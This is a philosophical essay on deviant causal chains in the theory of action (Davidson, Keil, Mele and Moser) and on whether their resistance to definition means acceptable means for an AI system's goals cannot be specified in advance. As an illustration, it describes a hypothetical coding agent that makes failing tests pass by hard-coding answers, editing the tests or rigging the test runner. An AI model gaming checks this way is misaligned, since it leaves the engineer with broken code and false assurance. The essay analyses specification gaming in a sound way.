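# Whether the failure to define deviant causation shows that acceptable means cannot be specified in advance

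## What a deviant causal chain is and what the argument claims

In a deviant causal chain, a person's intention, or their beliefs and desires, cause the result they wanted, but in such a way that they did not bring it about intentionally. For example, a man's desire for his rival's death might lead to that death without his having killed the rival on purpose. Philosophers of action have tried since the 1960s to define what goes wrong in such cases, but they have not agreed on a definition.

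Their difficulty resembles one in the design of artificial intelligence. People who set an AI system a goal usually care how the system reaches it, so they need a way to convey which means are acceptable. The argument is that because decades of philosophy have not produced a definition of the right way for an intention to bring about its result, nobody can write down beforehand the right ways for a machine to reach its goal. The machine would then have to learn them, or somebody would have to judge them as they came up. This argument conflates several claims, which are easier to distinguish after looking at the philosophy.

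### The causal theory of action

A person's arm can go up because he raises it, or because somebody tickles him in his sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the arm's going up from the raising of it. According to the causal theory of action, the answer is a certain kind of cause, because behaviour is intentional action when suitable mental states of the agent cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* describes this as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. It took its modern form in papers that the American philosopher Donald Davidson wrote from 1963 on, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

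Davidson first explained action by two mental states, a desire for some end and a belief that the action would serve it, and later gave intentions a separate place. He held that the desire and belief cause the action, rather than merely making sense of it. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip reasonable. But suppose Larry went only for the haircut. In Davidson's view, only causation can distinguish the two reasons, because the desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

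Stripped down, the theory comes to this:

> A bodily movement B is an intentional action if and only if mental states S₁, …, Sₙ cause B.

One can construct counterexamples to this account by keeping the mental states and the movement but changing how they are connected. The mental states still cause the movement, but by a route that nobody would count as acting.

### The climber, the gunman and the driver

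Davidson gave the most famous counterexample himself. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Yet the case meets every condition in the formula, because he has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and together they cause a movement that would make sense in light of them.

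Adding an extra mental step does not help much. Suppose the theory also required the climber's belief and desire to produce a further desire, the desire to loosen his hold. Davidson replied that one then has to ask how they produced the further desire, and how that desire loosened his hands. Starting from an intention instead of a belief and a desire does not help either. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Geert Keil points out that one can retell the story so that the climber forms the intention to let go, there and then, and only after that loses control of his hands.

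The second case comes from Daniel Bennett, and Davidson made it well known. A man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. The shot misses by a wide margin but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Unlike the climber, this man certainly did something on purpose, because he fired a gun at a person. But it seems wrong to say that he *killed* the person intentionally, even though he meant to kill him, acted on that intention, and caused the death by doing so.

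The third case is older. A nephew wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. While he is driving, the thought makes him so agitated that he loses control and fatally hits a pedestrian. The dead man is the uncle. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this case in 1966, and Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, traces the first formulation of the problem to a 1964 paper of Chisholm's. In computer science, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention for AI agents, uses a version with a nephew called Louis to show that intention depends on how the agent pictures the world. Louis thinks of the uncle and the pedestrian as two people. He intends to kill his uncle but not the pedestrian, and he does not intentionally cause his uncle's death by running the pedestrian over.

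### Kinds of deviance

The climber is a case of *basic deviance*, in which the trouble lies between the mental state and the bodily movement. The gunman is a case of *consequential deviance*, in which the trouble lies between the movement and its further effects. (Several other pairs of terms are in use, including "primary" and "secondary", and not all of them mark quite the same distinction.) Keil's test is whether the agent did anything intentionally. In consequential deviance the agent always did, even if it was only pulling a trigger, while in basic deviance the agent did not act at all and the movement just happened to them.

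The two kinds differ in whether the deviation occurs after the agent has acted, not in whether it occurs outside his body. Keil quotes a case of Stoecker's in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting a substance that has no effect. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting settles his stomach. The deviation occurs inside his body but after he has acted, so the case is of the same kind as the wild pigs case.

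Chisholm's driver is hard to classify. Keil describes him simply as reckless and groups him with the gunman, since driving a car is intentional. But if nerves make him swerve, the case looks much more like that of the climber whose grip loosens. Bernstein's *Deviant Causation and the Law* gives a variant that doesn't involve nerves. Jane is on her way to buy the hatchet with which she plans to murder Jacintha when she fails to see a pedestrian on a crossing and kills her, and the pedestrian happens to be Jacintha. At that point Jane has barely begun to carry out her plan. The stories are similar, but a condition that dealt with the nervous driver would not automatically deal with Jane.

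In the nephew's case and in Jane's, the agent also has no idea who is in front of the car, which suggests a third kind of deviance, *tertiary deviance*, which comes from a mistaken assumption of the agent's or from the history of the mental state. Mele introduced it with the example of a student, Fred, who is taking a machine-marked multiple-choice test. Fred circles letters on the question sheet, planning to copy them onto the answer sheet later. He is confident that the answer to question 45 is the word "bee", which is next to the letter *a*, but his pencil slips and he circles *b*, which happens to be correct. When he copies his answers, he sees the circled *b* and fills in the space for *b*, intending to give the right answer, and he does.

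Mele concludes that Fred did not give the right answer intentionally, because it was too much of an accident. But the intention moved Fred's hand in the ordinary way, and filling in that space was itself giving the right answer, so neither link in the chain is at fault. The problem arose earlier, before Fred formed the intention he acted on. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, agrees that it arose there and attributes it to a processing error in which Fred confused the word "bee" with the letter.

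Keil separates three things that can happen when unforeseen events interfere with a plan. The action may fail. The agent may notice, adjust, and succeed anyway. Or the agent may not manage to adjust, but the wanted result occurs regardless. Only the third case is a deviant chain, so an unforeseen event does not make a chain deviant by itself. Because the wanted result also occurs in deviant chains, looking at the result alone will not reveal the deviance.

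### From intentions to instructions

Davidson added the phrase "in the right way" to the bare formula. On this version, someone acts with a certain intention if the action is "caused in the right way by attitudes and beliefs that rationalize it". Attitudes and beliefs rationalize an action if they show what the agent saw in it. "Non-deviance" is a name for whatever property "in the right way" stands for. Davidson had by then given up hope of spelling the phrase out, and he called the result incomplete and unsatisfactory.

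Spelling it out would mean giving an *analysis*: a non-circular statement of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a concept to apply in every possible case. The conditions must include every real intentional action and exclude every case like the climber's. They cannot include the phrase "in the way typical of intentional action", because that would be circular. Since they must hold in every possible case, the wild pigs example counts against a proposal however rare such cases are. Keil adds that a definition as such cannot have counterexamples, since people may define a term as they please. The example counts only against a definition that is supposed to capture what people already mean by doing something intentionally. Some philosophers have a different aim. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, tries to build concepts that are useful for theory and accepts that this requires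 some departure from common usage.

A *specification* is a statement of what a system should do, fixed before the system acts. Examples include a reward function (a rule that scores a system's behaviour during training), a formal rule and a written policy. A specification may include a *route constraint*, which is a requirement on how the system reaches its goal.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs software by itself, to make a project's failing tests pass. A test here is a short piece of code that gives a program an input and compares the output with the correct answer. Say the program should add 8% tax to a price. The tests feed it 100 and 250 and expect 108 and 270, but the program leaves the tax out and returns 100 and 250. The agent has at least three options:

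- It can repair the program, so that the tax comes out right for every price.
- It can hard-code the expected answers, adding lines that return 108 for 100 and 270 for 250 and leave every other price wrong.
- It can edit the tests so that they expect 100 and 250.

All the tests pass whichever of these the agent does. The engineer, who wanted the repair, is the agent's *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Hard-coding the answers and editing the tests are examples of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a specification in a way its author did not intend. When the specification is a reward or a score, this is usually called reward hacking. "Do not edit the tests" would be a route constraint.

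Forbidding every surprising route would be a mistake, because people want some surprises from a capable system. DeepMind (2020) compared a move by its Go program AlphaGo, which startled human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol, with the behaviour of an agent that flipped a Lego block over when its designers wanted something else. It placed such solutions on a spectrum and said that it had no objective way to distinguish good solutions from gaming.

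### The argument in four steps

Nobody seems to have published the whole inference that leads from the climber to the coding agent. A reconstruction would go like this:

1. Every proposed analysis of non-deviance has met counterexamples.
2. So no finite statement can capture the right routes.
3. So nobody can write the right routes into an AI system's objective.
4. So an AI system must learn the right routes, or someone must judge them case by case.

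Step 1 is a claim about the historical record, and a lack of agreement among philosophers isn't enough to establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that there is no agreed solution, but philosophers can fail to agree on an analysis that is correct. Mele thought in 1987 that others had already solved the problems of basic and consequential deviance, and two years later Adams offered a condition meant to handle the case of Fred as well. For step 1 to be true, there must be a counterexample to each of these proposals and to all their rivals. People's verdicts on those counterexamples must also be firm, since a disputed verdict refutes very little.

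Getting from there to step 2 requires two assumptions. The first, needed to move from "has not" to "cannot", is that either the failures so far are a fair sample of all possible attempts, or something about the subject guarantees that the next attempt will fail too. The second is that a finite statement of the right routes would have to be an analysis. A list of forbidden routes is a finite statement, and so is a definition that gets the wild pigs wrong and nearly everything else right. Step 2 follows only if such statements do not count as capturing the right routes.

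Step 3 depends on "right" meaning the same thing throughout. In the philosophers' cases the right routes are those that make a result intentional, but for the engineer they are the acceptable ones. An agent that plans to edit the tests and then edits them has made them pass intentionally, though by an unacceptable route. Step 3 also assumes that an objective can keep a system to the right routes only if it states them completely. It does not concern what happens in training once the specification is written. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that come to pursue an undesired goal even though the specification was correct, a problem that would remain if step 3 were false.

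Step 4 requires that learning and case-by-case judgment be the only alternatives to writing, and that neither fail for the same reason writing does. Learning may not meet the second condition, because a trained model is itself a finite list of numbers, usually fixed before the system is put to use. Anyone who accepts step 2 needs to explain how such a list could contain what no finite statement can. Human judgment meets the condition only if people can recognise an acceptable route without having a definition of one, much as most people who hear about the climber can tell immediately that he did not let go on purpose.

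## Why Davidson gave up on defining "the right way"

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, he thought that somebody could define "the right way" without circularity. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up, partly because the attempts so far had failed, but also because he had come to think that a successful definition would amount to a scientific law of a kind that cannot exist. If he was right, his argument would supply the ground that step 2 of the reconstruction lacks for moving from "nobody has defined it" to "nobody can".

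### From optimism to despair

In the introduction to his collected essays, Davidson recalled an "optimistic footnote" in the 1963 paper, where he anticipated a full set of sufficient conditions but did not provide one. In a note to "Intending" (1978), he confirmed that he had believed in 1963 that a non-circular account was possible.

The same paper already contained grounds for pessimism. Davidson argued there that generalizations linking reasons to actions cannot be sharpened into laws that yield reliable predictions. A person usually has several considerations in mind, and it often becomes clear only afterwards which one was the reason for the action. This did not trouble him at the time. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows that the rock broke it, without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. In the same way, one could know that a desire caused an action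 without having a law about desires.

"Freedom to Act" took a different approach, asking what it is to be free to do something. Davidson's candidate answer was that a person can do a thing intentionally if he would do it, given beliefs and desires that rationalize it. Turning this into a definition requires saying when such beliefs and desires lead to intentional action. So a definition of freedom, a definition of intentional action and a law of human behaviour are either all possible or all impossible. He thought that none of them was possible without circular terms or "generous caveats".

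He tested this on proposals by other philosophers. Paul Churchland had suggested roughly the following law: if a person wants something, believes a certain act is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and knows how and is able to perform the act, then he performs it. Davidson objected that nobody can tell which want is overriding except by seeing which one the person acts on. A person can also meet all the conditions and do nothing, because he never puts the want and the belief together. Alvin Goldman proposed a simpler law for acts directly in a person's power, which held that wanting to do the act is enough if conditions are normal. But a want may produce no act, or it may produce the right type of act by a route that makes the act unintentional.

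### Whether the climber or the pigs are harder

Davidson was more pessimistic about the kind of deviance in the climber's case than about the kind in the wild pigs case. David Armstrong had proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would, and Davidson was not sure whether a condition like that could deal with the wild pigs. But he wrote that the problem of strange causal chains inside the agent, as in the climber's case, "seems to me insurmountable".

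One can see why he thought so. The gunman has some idea of what should happen after he fires, so one can compare the stampede with that idea. But the climber has no plan for how his wish should move his fingers, and neither does anyone else.

Keil holds the reverse, that consequential deviance is the harder kind. He considers whether a natural science could supply what philosophers leave unspecified. In the climber's case it perhaps could, because something may go wrong between brain and hand that a physiologist could find. In the case of the pigs there is no such fault to find, because the gunman deliberated, aimed and fired in the ordinary way, and the pigs' running was consistent with the laws of nature. Keil says there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant chains.

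The two positions are compatible, since Davidson wanted a definition built from beliefs and desires, while Keil was assessing what physiology could contribute. The climber example may rule out the first project without ruling out the second. Keil's ranking matters more for the argument about AI, because a principal who restricts an agent's means is mostly worried about events in the world, such as changes to files, and much less about what connects the agent's internal states to its outputs.

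### The argument from laws

Davidson's general reason for despair takes up about a page of "Freedom to Act". It starts from a crude statement and improves it:

1. If a man has beliefs and desires that rationalize an action, he performs it intentionally. (This is false, since people have plenty of reasons on which they never act.)
2. If he has such beliefs and desires, *and they cause him to do it*, he performs it intentionally. (This is better, but the climber still gets through.)
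3. If he has such beliefs and desires, *and certain further conditions hold that exclude every wrong chain*, he performs it intentionally.

Davidson argued that the last version no longer needs the word "cause", because it is now a law that an intentional action of this type occurs whenever these conditions hold. He thought that we speak of causes where we lack detailed and accurate laws, and called the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance". Anyone who completed the definition would have supplied such a law.

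If the law speaks only of beliefs, desires and the like, it will need terms such as "overriding", which leave the hard part for the reader to fill in. It will also have exceptions, because an injury can always come between a decision and a movement. Davidson thought that making the conditions exact would require stating them in physical, or at least behavioural, terms. But the conditions would still guarantee an intentional action, which is a mental notion, so the result would be a strict law connecting the physical with the mental. According to Davidson, there are no such laws.

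The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* writes out the form that such a law would take:

> (M₁ & M₂ & M₃ & P₁) → P₂

For the climber, M₁ would be his wish to be rid of the weight, M₂ his belief that loosening his hold would do it, and P₂ the opening of his fingers. M₃ and P₁ are the mental and physical conditions that the finished definition supplies to ensure that the wish and belief cause the movement "in the right way". If we fill in a particular wish and belief and note which movement they produce under those conditions, we have an exceptionless law that predicts a bodily movement from partly mental conditions. Anyone who denies that there are such laws must therefore reject the definition, whatever its details.

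The argument is weakest at the step where "cause" drops out of the definition. A definition can keep that word and still be useful. For example, drowning is roughly death caused by breathing in water. That definition sorts deaths well enough, even though nobody can derive from it how much water will kill a given swimmer. A definition of intentional action might likewise require that the intention cause the movement through a process with some describable feature. We could then use it to classify past movements, but not to predict future ones. To rule this out, Davidson would have to show that only an exact description of the whole process can separate the right causal chains from the wrong ones, and "Freedom to Act" contains no argument for that.

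### Anomalous monism

The claim that no strict laws connect mind and body comes from "Mental Events" (1970), in which Davidson set out a theory he called anomalous monism. He began with three principles that seem to contradict one another:

- **Interaction:** mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. If somebody sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to sink it.
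- **Cause and law:** wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. A strict law is one without exceptions.
- **Anomalism:** no strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

The first two together seem to require strict laws about mental events, which the principle of anomalism rules out. Davidson responded by distinguishing an event from its descriptions. In an example he had given in 1963, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but it would be absurd to look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. Any strict law covering the two events would describe them in other terms, probably those of physics.

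Davidson thought the same holds for a decision and the movement it causes. Some strict law covers them, but only under physical descriptions. So the decision must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event as well as a mental one. This is the monism, the view that there is only one kind of event. It is called "anomalous", meaning "not under a law", because no strict law applies to the decision as a decision.

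The theory bears on Wittgenstein's question about the arm. A second *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with complete knowledge of physical law, we could in principle predict that an arm will rise, but not whether someone will be raising it. Similarly, a physicist could predict that the climber's fingers will open, but not deduce whether he let go.

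Davidson thought that mental descriptions resist strict laws because of how people ascribe beliefs and desires. Suppose we try to define the belief that it is raining without mental words, say as a tendency to pick up an umbrella. A man with the belief will have this tendency only if he wants to stay dry, recognises the umbrella and does not think it is broken. Each of these conditions is also mental and needs its own caveats. We also try to interpret a person as reasonable on the whole, a standard that has no place in physics, and we revise what we said about his earlier beliefs when he does something new. Davidson wrote that philosophers had abandoned the attempt to define mental concepts in terms of behaviour because they were persuaded that there was "system in the failures", and not merely because every attempt had been inadequate.

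Davidson's case therefore rested on more than extrapolation from failed definitions, but he said that nothing he could offer on this point deserved the name of proof, and later commentators have had trouble finding one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* goes through several reconstructions and finds gaps in all of them. The interdependence of mental states is not enough, because all systems of measurement have that character, as Davidson acknowledged in 1995. William Child appealed to the complexity of the circumstances that bear on what a person will do. But the full conditions under which a struck match lights are also enormously complex, and Child does not explain why a strict physical law can include such factors when a psychological one cannot. The possibility of interference does not settle the matter either, since one can answer it by adding more conditions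 to the law.

The best-known objection to anomalous monism is that it leaves the mind with no causal role, a result philosophers call epiphenomenalism. If every strict law is physical, then the climber's desire seems to have its effects because of its physical properties, and the fact that it was a *desire* seems to make no difference. This would be especially awkward for Davidson, whose theory of action began with the claim that reasons cause actions. The reply is that causation holds between events, however one describes them. If the desire and the brain event are one event, and the brain event caused the movement, then the desire caused it. The argument for anomalous monism also has mental causation as a premise, so nobody who accepts the argument can deny mental causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this gives mental events a kind of causal power, but not that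 it answers every version of the objection. One can still ask whether anything would have gone differently if that event had not been a desire.

Even if anomalous monism is correct, it excludes only exceptionless laws and allows rough ones. The encyclopedia's example is that believing one is pregnant causes people to stop smoking, which is mostly true and which Davidson could accept. His argument would also allow a statement of the right way that held "other things being equal". Many route constraints do not connect mind and body. "Do not edit the tests" is about files, and an engineer can check whether the coding agent obeyed it without settling what the agent believed or wanted. The argument from laws therefore gives step 2 little support, since at most it excludes a complete and exact account of how mental states must produce an action.

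### What he kept

In "Intending", Davidson still held that reasons cause actions, although he had given up on defining the right way for them to do so.

Davidson wrote that his account had achieved a reduction that is "not definitional but ontological". An ontological reduction is a claim about what exists. When somebody acts with an intention, there are desires, beliefs and the action itself, but no extra inner event of willing. We can accept this without a definition, just as we can be certain that a dance consists only of bodily movements without being able to say which movements make a dance. He treated freedom the same way, as a causal power of the agent that nobody could define without mentioning intention.

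Davidson soon had to add intending to the inventory. A man may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer, so intending must be possible without any action. By the end of the 1970s he regarded this kind of intending as the basic notion, on which acting with an intention depends, but adding it did not renew his hope of defining "the right way."

### The remark of 1985

In a 1985 reply to essays on his work, quoted by Keil, Davidson also argued that an intention cannot specify everything about the intended act that affects how desirable it is. However detailed the intention, he said, there will be endless ways of fulfilling it that the agent neither wants nor intends.

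Davidson's 1963 paper contains an earlier version of this thought. He wrote there that a person who wants to turn on the light does not want to make one particular movement at one particular moment. Indefinitely many actions would satisfy the want, and all of them are equally eligible as its object. By 1985 he no longer treated all such actions as acceptable to the person. An unacceptable one might be turning on the light by shoving a sleeping guest against the switch.

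This argument is about the gap between a description of a goal and the many events that would fit it, not about how a mental state produces a movement. It does not depend on anomalous monism either. Even if a neuroscientist found a strict law linking desires to movements, an intention would still be a short description of an act with indefinitely many features. An instruction to a machine leaves the same gap. An agent told to "make the failing tests pass without editing them" could still hard-code the expected results. If the engineer forbids that too, the agent could alter the program that runs the tests so that it always reports success. Keil adds that plans have the same problem as simple intentions, because even an elaborate plan contains less detail than the world does.

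That makes the 1985 remark more relevant to specifying means than the argument from laws, but it does not prove that specification is impossible. A short phrase can exclude endlessly many cases, as "without injuring anybody" excludes all the ways of turning on a light that injure somebody. Whether a manageable number of such phrases could exclude *every* unwanted way depends on how much the unwanted ways have in common, and the fact that there are endlessly many of them does not show this.

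## Conditions requiring the outcome to follow the agent's plan

The victim's death by trampling fits the gunman's intention to kill him, but not the gunman's plan, which was to kill him with a bullet. Several philosophers have therefore tried to define the right way as the planned way, so that a person brings about a result intentionally only if it happens more or less as he planned. Their proposals mainly address consequential deviance, where the agent has already done something on purpose and the deviation occurs afterwards.

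### Matching the agent's reasoning

Armstrong asked what must be added to "he tried to do it" to get "he did it intentionally". The attempt must do more than cause the result, because the gunman's attempt did cause the death. Armstrong added that the chain of causes must correspond, at least roughly, to the practical reasoning by which the agent decided what to do. As Davidson spelled it out, the gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, and that the bullet would fly into the victim's body and kill him. The actual events follow this sequence only until the bullet is in the air, so Armstrong's condition excludes the case of the pigs. It also excludes the nephew's case, since he never reasoned that he would kill his uncle by losing control of the car.

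Jerome Shaffer had proposed something similar in 1968, in reply to Chisholm. He held that when an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if he also brings about the means intentionally. The nephew killed his uncle by running down a pedestrian, which he did not do intentionally, so Shaffer concluded that Chisholm's counterexample fails.

This is harder to apply to the gunman, because we first have to decide what his means were. If his means were just firing the gun, he did that intentionally, and the death still counts as intentional. If they include everything that led from the shot to the death, the stampede was one of them, and he did not start it intentionally, so the death does not count as intentional. This second reading gives the right answer about the pigs, but it is too strict for other cases. A person who shoots someone in the ordinary way does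 not intentionally bring about each stage of the powder's burning, and may not know that there are any stages.

Shaffer's condition also contains the word "intentionally", which it is supposed to help define. It can avoid circularity if one applies it to the means, then to the means to those means, and so on back to a bodily movement that the agent makes without doing anything else first. But the condition then presupposes that this movement is intentional, so it cannot resolve the climber case.

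Keil further objects to Shaffer that taking all the appropriate steps may not be enough. Once the agent has taken them, he still relies on the causes he has set going to run as expected. He might intentionally do everything he planned and then get the result he wanted by a route he had not thought of.

### How close the match must be

Carl Ginet gives an example of a small departure from a plan. A forward kicks the ball hard at the goal, meaning to score. The goalkeeper deflects it slightly, but not enough to keep it out. Ginet thinks the forward still kicked the ball into the goal intentionally, and Keil agrees.

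If the events had to match the plan exactly, the goal would not count, and neither would almost anything else people do, since no plan contains every detail of what happens. Armstrong therefore needed the word "roughly", but it leaves open how much departure is too much. Keil describes a gunman who seems to have hit his victim squarely in the head, until it turns out many years later that the bullet had bounced off a nearby rock. Keil treats this as a deviant chain that nobody had noticed. Yet every step in the reasoning that Davidson listed took place: the gun fired, the bullet flew, it entered the body and the man died. To exclude the ricochet, we would have to add that the bullet must fly straight. If we make the same addition for the footballer, his goal no longer counts. The remaining difference is that the ball turned a little and the bullet presumably turned a lot, and we cannot tell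 from Armstrong's condition where to draw the line between them.

The philosopher Andreas Kemmerling objected to Keil with a version of the case in which the gunman has a more detailed plan. The gunman intends from the start to kill the man *with a well-aimed shot to the head*, and he has noticed the pigs but dismissed a stampede as too unlikely. The stampede then clearly conflicts with part of his intention. Keil replied that this is no longer a deviant chain, because the gunman simply failed to do what he intended.

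An engineer can use the same device. If she tells the coding agent to make the tests pass *by correcting the tax calculation*, an agent that edits the tests has failed to satisfy her instruction, rather than satisfying it by a strange route. The longer instruction still leaves other gaps.

### Luck and foreknowledge

Ginet's own condition is that the agent "must not be too lucky". This seems to distinguish the two cases, since the forward was a little lucky and the gunman was extremely lucky, but a person can be lucky in different respects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an assassin who fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss, but who hits and kills his target. He was very lucky, although the bullet did exactly what he had planned. On the legal view Ashton reports, the assassin directly intended the killing, since otherwise people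 could attempt long shots with impunity.

An outcome can also depend little on luck and still not be intentional. Imagine that the pigs are so nervous, and the victim so badly placed, that any gunshot in the area will almost certainly lead to his death, but the gunman doesn't know this. If he fires and the man dies, little luck is involved, yet the gunman has not killed him intentionally. Ginet's condition therefore has to concern luck relative to the plan, which brings back the question of how closely events must match the plan.

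Luck seems to affect what people ordinarily call intentional. In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people judge an outcome intentional when they see the agent's desire for it as a strong cause of it. If the outcome was left to chance, they see the desire as a weak cause and are less willing to call the outcome intentional. On this account the judgment is a matter of degree, so a definition with a sharp threshold is unlikely to capture it.

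Christoph Lumer's test, which he offered in place of a threshold, is whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication beforehand. The forward presumably would have, so he scored intentionally. Lumer reasoned that ordinary uncertainty cannot make a result unintentional, because success is never certain and everyone has to act on probabilities, but that some complications fall outside what an agent can be said to have reckoned with. Keil adopts the test but adds that it can be used only after the event.

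The answer, however, depends on how much we imagine the agent knowing. If the gunman knew only that his shot would miss and frighten some pigs, he would aim again. If he knew that the pigs would then trample his victim, he might fire as he did, and be glad that nobody would find a bullet in the body. He would then pass Lumer's test, although he did not kill the man intentionally, because in fact he knew nothing about the pigs when he fired. Keil points out that an agent who had considered the complication would either have included it in his plan or tried to avoid it, and that neither case would be deviant. That is true of a gunman who knew about the pigs, but the fact that this gunman would have welcomed what happened does not show that he killed the man intentionally.

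Lumer's test suits the engineer's problem better than the one he designed it for, because she wants to know whether a route is acceptable, and what she would have approved of is directly relevant to that. She would not have let the agent go ahead if she had known it would edit the tests. But she can apply the test in advance only to routes she or somebody else has thought of.

### Mele and Moser's analysis

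In 1994 Mele and Paul Moser published a much fuller analysis in a paper called "Intentional Action". It combines a plan, the agent's evidence, skill and reliability. In slightly simplified form, a person intentionally does something at a given time if and only if:

1. She does it, and her doing it is an action.
2. In doing it she suitably follows, and so is suitably guided by, a plan embedded in her intention.
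3. Either the process by which she does it does not diverge significantly from the process that her evidence indicates, or her doing it shows a suitably reliable skill at doing it in that way.
4. The route she follows is a suitably reliable means to success in her circumstances, so that an informed observer could reasonably predict that it would work, and this reliability depends appropriately on her having suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds.

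The gunman fails clause 3 because his evidence suggested that the victim would die from a bullet wound, and he had no skill at killing people by frightening pigs. The nephew who swerves out of nervousness fails clause 2 because he is not following a plan when he hits his uncle.

Mele and Moser arrived at these clauses through less violent cases. In one, Ann hands out admission slips at a concert hall, blue ones to men and red ones to women. She wears gloves and takes the slips from her pockets without looking at them. The slip she gives Harry is white litmus paper that turns blue as soon as a bare hand touches it, so he ends up with a blue slip, as she intended. Ann did what she always does, but clause 3 excludes the case because her evidence indicated that the slip was already blue when it was still white.

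Clause 4 deals with a gambler, Mike, who wins $20 if he throws anything except a double six. He throws a seven. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, so his success was predictable. Mele and Moser nonetheless deny that he intentionally threw something other than a double six, because he had no control over how the dice landed.

Joshua Gert argued in 2004 that people can act intentionally without being able to change the probability of success, which would count against this verdict. Suppose someone sets off a device that has a 92% chance of killing a person, and it does. She has no more control over whether the device works than Mike has over the dice, but it would be odd to deny that she killed intentionally. Mele and Moser might answer that choosing to set it off gives her enough control. But Mike also chose to throw the dice, so by that standard he would have enough control too.

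The analysis gives the expected answers about the pigs and the driver, but its qualifications are a weakness. The original wording uses "suitably", "significantly" and "appropriately" a total of eight times. If "suitably reliable" means as reliable as intentional action requires, the analysis is circular. If it means something else, somebody has to say how reliable that is. A reasonable defence is that the ordinary notion of doing something intentionally is itself vague, so a precise definition would misdescribe it. This defence would also weaken the argument about AI, because failing to find a sharp boundary in a vague concept does not show that nobody can write a usable rule. A principal can choose a threshold, for example by forbidding any change outside one folder.

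### A definition for artificial agents

Computer scientists have produced definitions of intention that contain no such qualifications. *The Reasons that Agents Act* starts from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

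The formal version uses a causal model, which is a diagram of variables with rules for how each depends on others. Some variables represent the agent's decision, some represent chance events, and some represent utility, the value of the result to the agent. A *setting* is one way in which everything outside the agent's control might turn out. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative policy, Y a set of outcomes and W a set of settings. The central condition is:

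> expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed, in the settings W, to what they would have been under π

Y and W must each contain only what is needed for this to hold. The restriction on Y excludes side effects, such as the destruction of the car, and the restriction on W excludes settings in which the outcome would have happened whatever the agent did.

Louis's model represents his own beliefs. It has separate variables for his uncle's death and the pedestrian's death, and only his uncle's death has any value for him. Guaranteeing the pedestrian's death if Louis stays at home would not make staying at home as good for him as setting out to kill his uncle, so he does not intend the pedestrian's death. The paper also proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model, and in Louis's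 model hitting this pedestrian does not affect his uncle.

### The wild pigs in a causal model

The definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* distinguishes from intentional action. It was not designed to solve the problem of deviant chains, but it specifies when an agent "intentionally causes" an outcome, so we can apply it to the gunman. Suppose first that he is trying to shoot the man, but knows about the pigs and thinks there is a small chance of a stampede.

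| Setting | Chance | If he fires | If he does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| His aim is good | 60% | The bullet kills the man | The man lives |
| He misses and the pigs stampede | 1% | The pigs kill the man | The man lives |
| He misses and nothing follows | 39% | The man lives | The man lives |

Suppose the man's death has a utility of 100 for the gunman, however it happens, and firing itself has no effect on his utility. Firing then has an expected utility of 61, and not firing has 0. If we guarantee the death only in the setting where his aim is good, the expected utility of not firing rises to 60. It matches the 61 for firing only if we also guarantee the death in the setting with the stampede. So W has to include both settings, and by this definition the gunman intentionally causes the death in both.

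On this account, the shooter even causes the stampede intentionally. We can raise the value of not firing to 61 by guaranteeing the bullet wound in the setting where he would have hit his target and the stampede in the setting where he would have missed. Neither guarantee is sufficient alone, so both outcomes belong to Y. But it seems wrong to say that he started the stampede intentionally when he was trying to shoot someone.

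A small change in the numbers reverses the verdict. If firing costs the gunman 5, its expected utility falls to 56. Guaranteeing the death where his aim is good then makes not firing worth 60, which is more than firing is worth, so the stampede is excluded. But if the chance of a stampede is 10% instead of 1%, with the chance of a hit unchanged, firing is worth 65 even after the cost, and the stampede is included again. The result depends on costs and probabilities, not on whether the man died in the way the gunman planned.

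In Bennett's story the gunman does not know about the pigs, so his own model has no setting in which he misses and the man dies. In that model his decision to fire does not cause a death by trampling. The definition therefore gives the right answer, that he did not intentionally cause one, but it does so because of what he failed to foresee. The answer also depends on how detailed his model is. If it contains only the decision to fire and a 60% chance that this kills the man, the actual events look like an ordinary success, because the model has no variable for how the man died.

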